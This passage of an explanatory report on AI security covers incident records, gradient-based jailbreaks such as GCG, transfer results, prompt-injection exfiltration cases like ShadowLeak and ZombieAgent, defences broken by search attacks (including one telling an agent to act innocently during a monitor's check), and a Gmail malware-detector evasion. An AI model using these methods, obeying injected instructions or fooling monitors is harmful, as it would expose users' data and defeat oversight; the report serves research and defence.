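Larger collections mostly count software flaws. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) could classify 6,639 of its 7,714 "incidents" involving language models. Of those, 6,297 came from three public vulnerability databases and the other 342 from a collection of AI harms and controversies. Vulnerability databases list flaws that someone found, whether or not anyone used them to break in.

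Such collections are still useful for learning what kinds of flaws AI software has. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories about packages that work with language models. The most common problems included running untrusted code and passing untrusted text to system commands. The overall pattern matched that of conventional software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most flaws in language-model software, but found that flaws in which the model takes part in the attack are a distinct group, and that a much larger share of them are critical. This fits the Cline and EchoLeak cases, where a prompt turned weaknesses in the surrounding software into a serious attack.

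CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities includes a flaw only if there is evidence that attackers have used it. Langflow's flaw is on the list, but EchoLeak, which has no known victims, would not qualify. The list isn't a full count of breaches, because it doesn't show how many Langflow servers attackers took over. It also leaves out thefts with stolen tokens, like the one at Salesloft, because they don't involve a new software flaw.

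### Did any breach use gradients?

No confirmed breach in these cases or studies involved a gradient-based attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent statement on the question, draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. It reports that there are relatively few documented incidents in real use and that attackers strongly prefer cheaper, more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and tampering with software suppliers. It also reports that attacks optimised against the target model "have not yet been weaponized on a large scale".

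Their statement is weaker support than it first appears, because it repeats part of the existing evidence and adds no new count. It relies on two earlier publications, including the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues that the popular claim's slogan comes from. The words "on a large scale" also leave open whether someone has used such an attack on a small scale.

The Agent Incident Registry covers generative AI and autonomous machines such as robots, but not malware scanners or phishing detectors, where computed attacks might occur. If an attacker used gradients to get a malicious file past a scanner, the registry would not include the attack even if the victim discovered exactly what had happened.

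Pustozerova and colleagues also separate attacks on AI systems from incidents in which an AI system harms outsiders. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, counts as such an incident because OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

### Which breaches leave a trace?

Exposed databases appear so often in news about AI security partly because they are easy to find and report on. Anyone can scan the internet for them, researchers can identify their owners, and journalists can count the rows. Security companies also gain publicity from finding them.

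The law also affects which breaches become public. Companies are often legally required to report the loss of personal data, and the figure of 20,225 Instagram accounts comes from one such official notice. But a company whose assistant gave a customer a manipulated answer may not have to tell anyone. Kumar and colleagues point out that a database of ordinary data breaches carries a warning that reporting laws skew its contents.

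Prompt injection can also hide the theft of data. Researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can search a user's email and the web. They hid instructions in an email for the agent to find private information and send it out as part of a web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from changing web addresses.

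Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how Radware then got around the fix. In the new attack, called ZombieAgent, the attacker's email supplied a web address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT could spell out the stolen data by opening the right addresses in order, without altering any of them. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025. Both attacks were demonstrations. If a criminal had used either one first, the victim might have had no evidence except a strange email. OpenAI would have had a better view of the traffic, so outsiders largely depend on providers to look for such attacks and report them.

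An attack that only changes an answer can leave even less evidence. If hidden text persuades an assistant to recommend one supplier over another, no data leaves the company and no password changes. Investigators would need the exact text the model received, which may be gone by the time they look. EU law requires some AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromise planted in small steps could go unnoticed for longer.

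The public record therefore probably overstates the share of breaches that come from conventional bugs and understates the share that come from prompts. It is less clear that the record misses computed prompts more often than handwritten ones. Both reach the model by the same route and have the same effects, and a computed string of gibberish would be easier to spot in a saved log than a polite handwritten request. However, faint computed changes to an image or a malicious file can escape notice altogether.

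Conventional breaches can go unnoticed as well. Fireworks AI first told its partners that the intruders had reached only synthetic test data, and took another six days to confirm which customer records they had taken, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*.

HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, looked for breaches that nobody had reported. Between July and November 2026, he sent nearly two million requests to AI services, each containing a unique fake secret, such as a password or a private web address. He then watched for anyone trying to use them. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports signs of compromise at at least three companies that host AI models. In several cases, strangers tried the fake credentials within hours. Moore could tell that someone had read a message, but not how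 they had got it. Some of the leaks may have come from resellers' routine logs of the requests they passed on, rather than from a break-in.

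## What does a gradient-based attack require, and does it beat writing by hand?

Gradient-based attacks could be missing from the record of breaches because they fail against real products, or because attackers have easier options. Knowing how these attacks work and how they compare with other methods in tests helps us judge which is more likely.

Developers train a model using gradients, which show how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss, the measure of the model's error. They change the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, does the same calculation for each number in the input, and changes the input in the direction that raises the loss.

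### One step along the gradient

The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method and wrote it, in slightly different notation, as:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. L is the loss for the correct answer, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, not its size, so every number in the input goes up or down by the same small amount, ε (epsilon), which the attacker chooses.

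Suppose a toy phishing detector uses only two numbers for each page, how closely the logo matches a bank's and how well established the web address is. It multiplies the first by 2, subtracts 3 times the second, and flags the page as phishing if the result is above zero. A phishing page with values of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The logistic function, a standard way to turn a score into a probability, gives a 57 per cent chance of phishing. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector assigns to the right answer, which here is 0.55.

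The gradient is −0.85 for the logo and +1.28 for the address, so lowering the first value and raising the second increases the loss. With ε set to 0.1, the attacker changes the values to 0.5 and 0.4, and the page gets through.

| | Logo match | Address | Score | Chance of phishing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 |
| After | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 45% | 0.80 |

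The score fell by 0.5, which is 0.1 times the combined size of the two weights, 2 and 3. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this fall grows with the number of inputs. If the detector read 10,000 numbers from a picture, with weights of the same average size, the attacker could get the same fall by changing each number by only 0.00002, which is too little for anyone to see.

Random changes work much less well because they mostly cancel out. In the toy example, only one of the four ways to move both numbers by 0.1 gets the page through. The more numbers an input has, the less likely random changes are to mostly push the same way.

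Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network behaves enough like a simple weighted sum for the same step to work. When they used it to alter pictures of handwritten digits, a neural network misread 89.4 per cent of them. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. The step also made a photo classifier mislabel a photo when ε was about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

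Taking one step is fast but doesn't find the best attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement that takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and gives better results. Projected gradient descent, which NVIDIA's red team used on models that process images, works similarly.

### Why text is harder to attack than pictures

An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but the smallest possible change to a language model's input is to swap one token for another, because the model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a swap is a large one, so a prediction based on the gradient can be badly wrong.

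For this reason, early attempts to compute attacks on chatbots mostly failed. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got much better results with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker writes a request that the model should refuse, adds 20 meaningless tokens after it, and chooses a target opening for the reply that agrees to the request. The loss is the negative log probability that the model produces this opening. Zou and colleagues found that a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to give the forbidden answer.

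GCG then improves the 20 tokens in rounds:

1. It calculates the gradient at each of the 20 positions. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change with any other token in that position. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
2. It picks 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each resulting prompt to measure the actual loss.
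3. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts the next round.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, so one string took 256,000 trial runs of the model, plus the gradient calculations.

GCG uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then chooses from it through trial runs. Zou and colleagues showed how much this matters by trying to make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output exact harmful sentences. GCG succeeded 88 per cent of the time. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that also tests a shortlist made with gradients but considers only one position per round, succeeded 25 per cent of the time. Two other gradient-based methods, PEZ and GBDA, never succeeded.

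The attack can also fail when the attacker moves the string into a real product, because the product receives characters and splits them into tokens again, possibly in different places. To avoid this, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, discarded every swap whose tokens changed when converted to characters and back.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple programs needing little computing power broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. Against language models, expert humans routinely did better than the programs, although researchers had expected the opposite. Nasr and Carlini both helped to create GCG, a gradient-based attack on language models, but in this paper, two years later, they and their colleagues call such attacks unreliable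 and generally recommend other methods.

### What the attacker needs

GCG needs a lot of computation as well as the weights of the target or a similar model. Microsoft's red team didn't report how much computation, but *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on defending models against prompt injection, allowed 10¹⁷ calculations for each attack on a model that uses about 3 billion of its weights at a time. It allowed 50 times as many for Llama-3.3-70B, which uses all 70 billion. On a chip that sustains 300 trillion calculations a second, reaching the smaller limit would take about five and a half minutes, and reaching the larger one would take more than four and a half hours.

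That limited the researchers to 20 test cases on the larger model. The attack succeeded in 12 of them when the model had no added defence, in 6 when it had one defence, and in 7 when it had another. So computed prompt injections can work on a fairly large model if the attacker has its weights and enough time. With less time, the results can be very poor. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) limited every method to an hour, and GCG never succeeded against the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The paper notes that GCG may have needed longer.

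A company or a well-funded criminal can afford four and a half hours on one chip, but the weights of most commercial chatbots are harder to get.

### Will a string computed on one model work on another?

Because the weights of commercial models are secret, Zou and colleagues computed strings on open models and tried them on commercial ones. They sent 388 harmful requests to five chatbots from 2023. The table compares the results when the requests were sent alone, with a handwritten instruction to begin the reply by agreeing, and with the computed strings.

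| Chatbot | Request alone | With the handwritten instruction | With one computed string | With any of four computed strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a success if at least one of the four strings worked, so it describes an attacker who tries them all. The results for GPT-3.5 may be high because developers trained Vicuna, one of the open models, on ChatGPT's replies, so the two models may have shared some weaknesses.

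The computed strings easily beat the handwritten instruction, but that instruction was only a few fixed words. The best shared jailbreak that Shen and colleagues tried on the same March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 worked much better than the instruction, although the two studies used different questions.

Zou and colleagues also found that small edits by hand could make a failed computed attack succeed. One of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all the reworded requests then worked.

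Success rates from this period warrant some caution. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a rambling or useless reply would pass. The paper says it follows the scoring used by Zou and colleagues.

Later models have been harder to attack this way. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improves on GCG and succeeded 82 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo with a string computed on Vicuna. Its success rates against GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were higher than GCG's but still low. Hofer and colleagues found that prompt injections computed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

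More computation doesn't necessarily help. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the strings transferred better to the commercial models during the first half of the 500 rounds and then transferred less well, even though the loss on the open models kept falling. The later rounds probably fitted the strings to quirks of the open models that the commercial ones didn't share.

Attacks on images have the same problem. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, reports that the basic method of taking repeated small steps fits the attacker's own model too closely and transfers worst among the gradient methods compared. The review also reports that many comparisons between transfer methods are unfair, since several newer methods do no better than an older one.

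Causing some mistake on an unfamiliar model is much easier than causing a particular one. *MissClick* (2026) tests computed changes to screenshots on two models that decide where to click on a screen. Images computed on one model caused errors in the other between 14 and 55 per cent of the time, but made it click on a spot the attacker had chosen less than 9 per cent of the time. An attacker would need that kind of control to make an AI agent press "Pay".

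### Filters and rate limits

Strings from GCG usually look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model predicts poorly, can detect them. Hofer and colleagues show a successful GCG injection in which scraps of unrelated words and code surround a plain command to send an email, a string that would stand out in most inboxes.

Attackers can adapt to these filters. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* describes an attack that uses suggestions from a second model, which writes more natural text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 37 attack papers, mentions strings that researchers computed to get past perplexity filters. But the search is harder, because the string must both work against the target model and read like natural language.

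Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can send, would stop an attacker from sending a product the 256,000 trial prompts that GCG needs. However, an attacker can run those trials on his own copy of another model and send the product only the resulting string. Rate limits are therefore a weak defence against a transfer attack that works the first time. They do slow down an attacker who has to test several strings on the product to find one that transfers.

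*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* tests its attack against two kinds of filter, but notes that a real product may also have automated monitoring and people who review suspicious requests. The attack also needs information that many products don't show to users, such as the probability of each token.

### Automated attacks that don't use gradients

Many attacks that researchers call "optimised" don't use gradients. Of the 37 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 14 use some kind of optimisation, and eight of those 14 don't use gradients.

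| Method | What guides the next attempt | What the attacker needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed with gradients | The derivatives of a model's loss | The weights of the target or a similar model | Fast gradient sign method, GCG |
| Automated without gradients | The target's replies, or scores based on them | Permission to send many inputs, and sometimes the model's token probabilities | Random search, prompts rewritten by a language model |
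| Written by hand | A person's judgement | The same access as any user or sender | Role-play, a false claim to be an administrator |

In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a typical gradient-free method, one language model writes the attacks and another scores them. The program then drops the weak attacks and has the first model rewrite the rest. The resulting attacks are readable sentences, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to catch them.

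Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a similar attack that starts by rewriting a command in ten styles, one of which disguises it as a system update. The attacking model then makes the command subtler if the product detects it, or more forceful if the product ignores it. *AutoDojo* (2026) says its own search needs few attempts because each rewrite, unlike a random token swap, responds to a diagnosis of why the last one failed.

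Some programs rewrite the attack strategy itself. *AutoRISE*, a 2026 paper by three Microsoft researchers (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri), describes a coding agent that edits a program for generating jailbreaks, checks how the results score and edits it again. On models the agent hadn't practised on, its average success rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative tested. The method needed no gradients or specialised chips.

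*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports that its random search, in which a program guesses blindly and keeps the best guesses, matches or outperforms gradient-based methods. This fits the earlier evidence that GCG depends heavily on its trial runs.

Attacks based on reinforcement learning are easy to misclassify because they use gradients but don't require the target's weights. The attacker's language model writes prompts, receives a score for each one and uses gradients to adjust its own weights so that later prompts score higher.

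### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues provide the best-known comparison. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and tried to break each one with attacks adapted to it. They used four kinds of attack:

- **Gradient.** They used GCG in its original form.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model had five attempts at each case in a session, with feedback after each attempt, and learned from 32 sessions per case.
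- **Search.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising prompts, another model graded the results from 1 to 10, and the program could query the target up to 800 times.
- **People.** More than 500 participants entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the AI agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The prompt injection tests mostly used AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent handles simulated email, travel bookings and workplace messages. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the planted command. The table shows the results for the automated attacks. For search-based attacks, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the defence added, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

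| Defence | How it is meant to work | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
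| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text makes a model forget a secret | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
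| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues tried a gradient-based attack on only one of the 12 defences, RPO, where it worked almost as well as reinforcement learning. For each defence, they chose the attack they expected to be most effective, which was rarely a gradient-based one. Their results therefore show that an attacker doesn't need gradients to break these defences, but not that gradients would have failed against the other 11.

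Most of the successful prompts were plain, plausible sentences. In one, the attacker told the agent that company policy required it to delete a certain file whenever it moved a meeting. A detector that blocked such sentences would also block a lot of legitimate office email.

The search needed little information about a defence. It beat MELON 76 per cent of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without a description of how MELON works. With that description, the attacking model soon added a note instructing the agent to behave innocently during MELON's second run, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent. A person could have written this adaptive attack by hand.

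### Did people beat the programs?

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search program on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search program succeeded on 69 per cent of them.

This comparison favours the people, because the researchers counted a success if any participant managed a combination, while the program had only one run at each. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. Together, the participants did better than both the program and the best individual. The competition didn't include RPO, so there is no comparison between people and gradient-based attacks.

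Most handwritten attempts also failed. The researchers report success rates for 30 pairings of a defence with a model, and in 23 of them fewer than one submission in ten worked. Many participants were beginners, and the prizes encouraged people to make their prompts as short as possible, which probably lowered the rates. But writing prompts by hand still depended on repeated attempts, as GCG does.

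The number of attempts was very different, though. When the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Few products would block a user for sending 13 messages. But the researchers gave the program the detectors' confidence scores, an advantage that an outsider might lack.

### Gradients against search on the same tasks

Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG, which uses gradients, and TAP, which uses search, to prompt injection and tested both on 80 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time and GCG 24.1 per cent, although only GCG used the model's weights. The researchers attribute GCG's lower success rate to its instability under a reasonable computing budget.

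Part of the difference arises because GPT-5, a far more capable model than the target, wrote TAP's prompts. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger attacking models write better injections, so TAP would probably have done worse with an attacking model as small as the target. The comparison is still realistic because attackers can rent a model like GPT-5, although models with safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks.

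TAP succeeded about 5 per cent of the time against GPT-5, one of the stronger commercial models of 2025. GCG couldn't attack GPT-5 directly because the model's weights are secret, and the strings computed on the open models didn't work on it.

These results cover only two methods, and better gradient methods may narrow the gap. The attack in *Heads of Security*, for example, came from an automated research process that kept improving an existing gradient attack. But the available comparisons on language models don't show that gradient attacks have a large enough advantage to make up for needing the model's weights.

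### A file detector where gradients worked well

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* shows a gradient-based attack working in much more favourable conditions. Gmail scans attachments for malware, using different scanners for different file types. A small neural network called Magika helps decide which scanner to use. If an attacker can make Magika misclassify a PDF as another file type, the malware may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect it.

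Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones. This gave the researchers, several of whom worked at Google, white-box access to one part of a closed product. They adapted GCG to change bytes in a file instead of tokens in a prompt. A byte has 256 possible values, and Magika uses only 1,536 bytes of each file, so the search space was far smaller than for text.

When the researchers allowed changes that could break the files, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90 per cent of the test files. To keep the files working, they changed only bytes that other software ignores, such as comments in a PDF. They then had to change 13 bytes to reach 90 per cent across seven common file types, and with more changes they succeeded every time.

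In a demonstration with Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. Besides using gradients, they had to choose a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, alter it to fool older file-type checks, and remove the ".pdf" ending, which would have made Gmail send the file to the PDF scanner anyway. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but a victim on another system might have had to put the ending back.

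The researchers then tested what would happen if Gmail kept Magika's weights secret. They trained a second copy of Magika from a different random start, computed attacks on the first copy, and tried them on the second. With 10 changed bytes, only 35 per cent of the attacks worked. But an attacker could train many copies and look for changes that fooled all of them, which brought the success rate close to that of a direct attack.

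The defence scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method. Without the key, an attacker can no longer train a close copy of the model. Even with 512 substitute models, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file, and Google added the defence to Gmail.

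The researchers report no success rate for the version of the attack that makes random changes instead of computing gradients, so the study doesn't establish how much the gradient helped. They do find that testing more than about 8,000 changes per round adds little, which they attribute to the gradient already picking out the important bytes.

A malware author may not need that precision. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of changed bytes, but they acknowledge that nobody looks at the bytes in a PDF comment, so changing a thousand is no more suspicious than changing ten. They also found that enough random changes could get past the new defence.

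## Why do attackers usually choose the cheaper attack?

Even an attacker who knows how to compute an attack may have no reason to pay for one. For each method available to him, he can multiply the chance of success by the value of succeeding and subtract the cost:

expected profit = chance of success × value − cost

An attacker picks the method with the highest expected profit, or leaves the target alone if none has a positive expected profit. That profit depends on the chance of success, the payoff and the cost of the attack. A laboratory success rate measures only the first, so it can't predict the attacker's choice alone.

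### A worked example

Suppose a fraudster wants a company's email assistant to send him confidential invoices. The prices and success rates here are invented. A handwritten prompt costs him $50, mostly for his time, and works in 30 per cent of attempts. A computed string costs $5,000 and works in 90 per cent.

If the invoices are worth $2,000 to him, the handwritten prompt has an expected profit of 0.3 × $2,000 − $50 = $550, while the computed string has an expected loss of $3,200. If they are worth $20,000, the expected profit is $5,950 from the prompt and $13,000 from the string. The string costs $4,950 more and raises his chance of success by 60 percentage points, so it is the better choice only if the invoices are worth more than $4,950 ÷ 0.6 = $8,250.

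But the fraudster can send more than one email. If the attempts are independent, the chance that five handwritten prompts all fail is 0.7⁵, or 16.8 per cent.

| Handwritten attack | Chance that at least one try works | Total cost | Value above which the computed attack pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at 30% | 30% | $50 | $8,250 |
| Five tries at 30% each | 83.2% | $250 | About $69,800 |
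| Seven tries at 30% each | 91.8% | $350 | None |
| Five tries at 2% each | 9.6% | $250 | About $5,900 |

The computed string costs $4,750 more than five tries of the handwritten attack and raises the chance of success by less than seven percentage points. Seven tries of the handwritten attack are both cheaper and more likely to work than the string, so paying for the string wastes money however valuable the invoices are.

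In the last row, the developer has hardened the assistant against handwritten prompts, but the computed string still works 90 per cent of the time. The threshold falls to about $5,900. It can't fall below $5,556, the target value at which the string only just covers its cost. A target worth less than $2,500 is no longer worth attacking by either method. Hardening would therefore push some attackers towards computed attacks and others towards a different victim.

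The fraudster doesn't have to choose one method in advance, as he does in the table. He could send up to five handwritten prompts, stop if one works, and pay for the computed string only if they all fail. This plan succeeds 98 per cent of the time and costs about $980 on average, so it is better than buying the string first, however much a successful attack is worth to him. He would buy the string in only 17 per cent of cases. Even if every attacker were willing to pay for a computed attack, most of their successful attacks would be handwritten.

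### Cheap jailbreaks and expensive tools

Bullwinkel and colleagues from Microsoft's red team apply this reasoning to language models in the last of their eight lessons. They start from the principle that no system is foolproof, so the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will produce it. Safety training can therefore make jailbreaks more expensive but can't rule them out.

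In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues judged that most models were cheap to jailbreak, and they say this explains why real attackers usually avoid expensive methods. This fits their experience of breaking products, but they give no prices, so readers can't work out how much harder jailbreaks would have to become before attackers changed methods.

Computing time probably adds little to the cost of a gradient-based attack, since a few hours on one chip can be enough. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that for malware, the costly part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious marks in common. He made this argument in a 2022 Twitter exchange, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He also bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale. An attacker who expects this must plan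 to earn back the cost of the tool in those few hours.

### Profit across a million victims

Most criminals on the internet try the same attack on many people rather than choosing one victim and then looking for a way in. This changes what counts as a cheap attack.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a typical year, although many neglect basic precautions. Someone who attacks a whole population has to make a profit on average, including on the attempts that fail. A careless habit can therefore go unexploited, contrary to the usual view in security that an attacker will find the weakest link. For example, some people protect a bank account with their dog's name, and anyone who learned the name could get in. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is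 worth.

In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley argues that planning for every possible attack suits high-security settings but not ordinary financial crime, where attackers have limited gains and real costs. These attackers need either a method whose cost stays low as the number of victims grows or an efficient way to find the few victims worth attacking.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* examines attacks that require separate effort for each victim. An attacker using this approach reaches far fewer people, so each victim must be worth more than average. He also has to identify these valuable victims before he spends money on attacking them. The fraudster in the example might pay $5,000 to get invoices worth $70,000, but only if he can tell from the outside which company has them.

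Reuse makes computed attacks more attractive than they are in the single-victim example, provided they keep working for long enough. If one string worked on every copy of the same assistant, the fraudster could pay for it once and send it to 1,000 companies. If emailing them cost almost nothing, the $8,250 threshold would then apply to the total value of all the targets, or $8.25 per company. However, someone could copy a handwritten prompt just as easily, and the string would lose its value as soon as the provider recognised and blocked it.

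### Attackers who keep their old exploits

Records of attacks on ordinary software can show whether criminals avoid unnecessary work. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a particular software flaw. Writing an exploit takes time and expertise, but running it again takes little effort, so the researchers expected attackers to keep using an old one until it no longer earned enough.

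In their model, the number of computers open to an exploit shrinks as owners install security updates. The attacker has to decide when to pay for a new exploit, and the best time to wait is:

T = (1/δ) · log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · M]

Here C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r is the revenue from each computer, and M is the number of extra computers the exploit would reach. The rate at which owners install updates is λ, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer if development costs more, and less if each computer brings in more revenue or the exploit reaches more extra computers. The formula applies only when C is large enough to make waiting worthwhile. An attacker with no development costs could use a new exploit at any time, as many security standards assume.

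The model implies that attackers who target many computers will be slow to adopt new exploits, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and rarely exploit a second flaw in the same version of a program. Allodi and colleagues tested this on attacks that Symantec's security software detected on more than a million computers, with up to three years of records for each. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers to see whether the later attack used the same flaw as the earlier one.

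In every category of software, attackers most often exploited the same flaw again. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had already reported that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it. Both studies used Symantec's data, so the earlier result is not independent confirmation. The results for servers were mixed. Allodi and colleagues had partly expected this because servers often have extra protection, which may force attackers to develop more than one exploit.

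This is good evidence that criminals will keep using a cheap method for years while it still works, but it has limits as evidence about AI products. Allodi and colleagues extracted the data in 2013, and the attacks targeted conventional flaws. Symantec's software identified attacks by known signatures, so the records probably undercount new exploits. The model also leaves out specialist groups that study a single valuable target, the attackers most likely to pay for a computed attack.

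Most mass attackers use shared exploits written by others, which they often buy or rent on criminal markets. The buyer of a finished tool needs neither the skill nor the time that went into making it. If someone sold a reliable tool for gradient-based attacks, the $5,000 in the example could fall sharply, even with the same mathematics.

### When fewer queries meant more work

Researchers who consider the cost of an attack often measure it by counting queries to the target. Apruzzese and colleagues use a 2021 competition to show how misleading that measure can be.

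The organisers gave contestants the code of ten phishing pages. Contestants had to change it so that each page looked the same but got past seven machine-learning detectors. They could submit any page to a detector and see the estimated probability that it was phishing, which had to fall below 10 per cent. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had used.

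| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | Two people |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Size not given |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | One person |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Size not given |

The winners' attack used 47 per cent fewer queries than the third-place attack, but it took much more time. One person took third place in 12 days, while the two winners took 42 days, or 84 person-days. The paper gives this as an eightfold increase, but 84 divided by 12 is 7.

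Even seven is a rough figure, because it counts calendar days and nobody recorded how many hours the contestants worked. The winners submitted nothing before day 31 and said they had waited to see how others did. But the difference in time would have to be far smaller for the winners' method to be cheaper for a criminal. At invented prices of $1 a query and $300 a day, they would have spent an extra $21,600 on labour to save $288 on queries.

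The scoring also influenced which methods the teams chose. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, wrote that they had considered building a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their minds when they saw that the leader had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt some details, since the timing doesn't fit, but they think the winners might have built the copy if the scores had been secret. The fourth team probably automated its 9,982 queries and needed little human effort. A criminal with no prize to win might well prefer automation, unless the product blocks rapid attempts, as Facebook's spam defences do.

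A 2020 malware competition run by the same organisers shows how little sophistication an attack may need. Contestants had to alter 50 malicious programs so that they still worked but got past a set of machine-learning detectors. The winners hid each one inside another program, a known trick that requires no gradients. All 50 got past every detector, including the winner of the contest's defence round.

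Academic papers rarely estimate the cost of this kind of expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 27 per cent did not mention cost, and that the papers that tried to measure it often left out human time and skill.

### What should a defender pay?

Defenders also weigh costs against benefits. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) ask when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one trained to be hard to fool with altered inputs, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training them can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

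Their model compares the errors a company would suffer with and without robust training. It assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model handles an attack no worse than any other input. If a successful attack costs the company as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model breaks even when:

z = A × p

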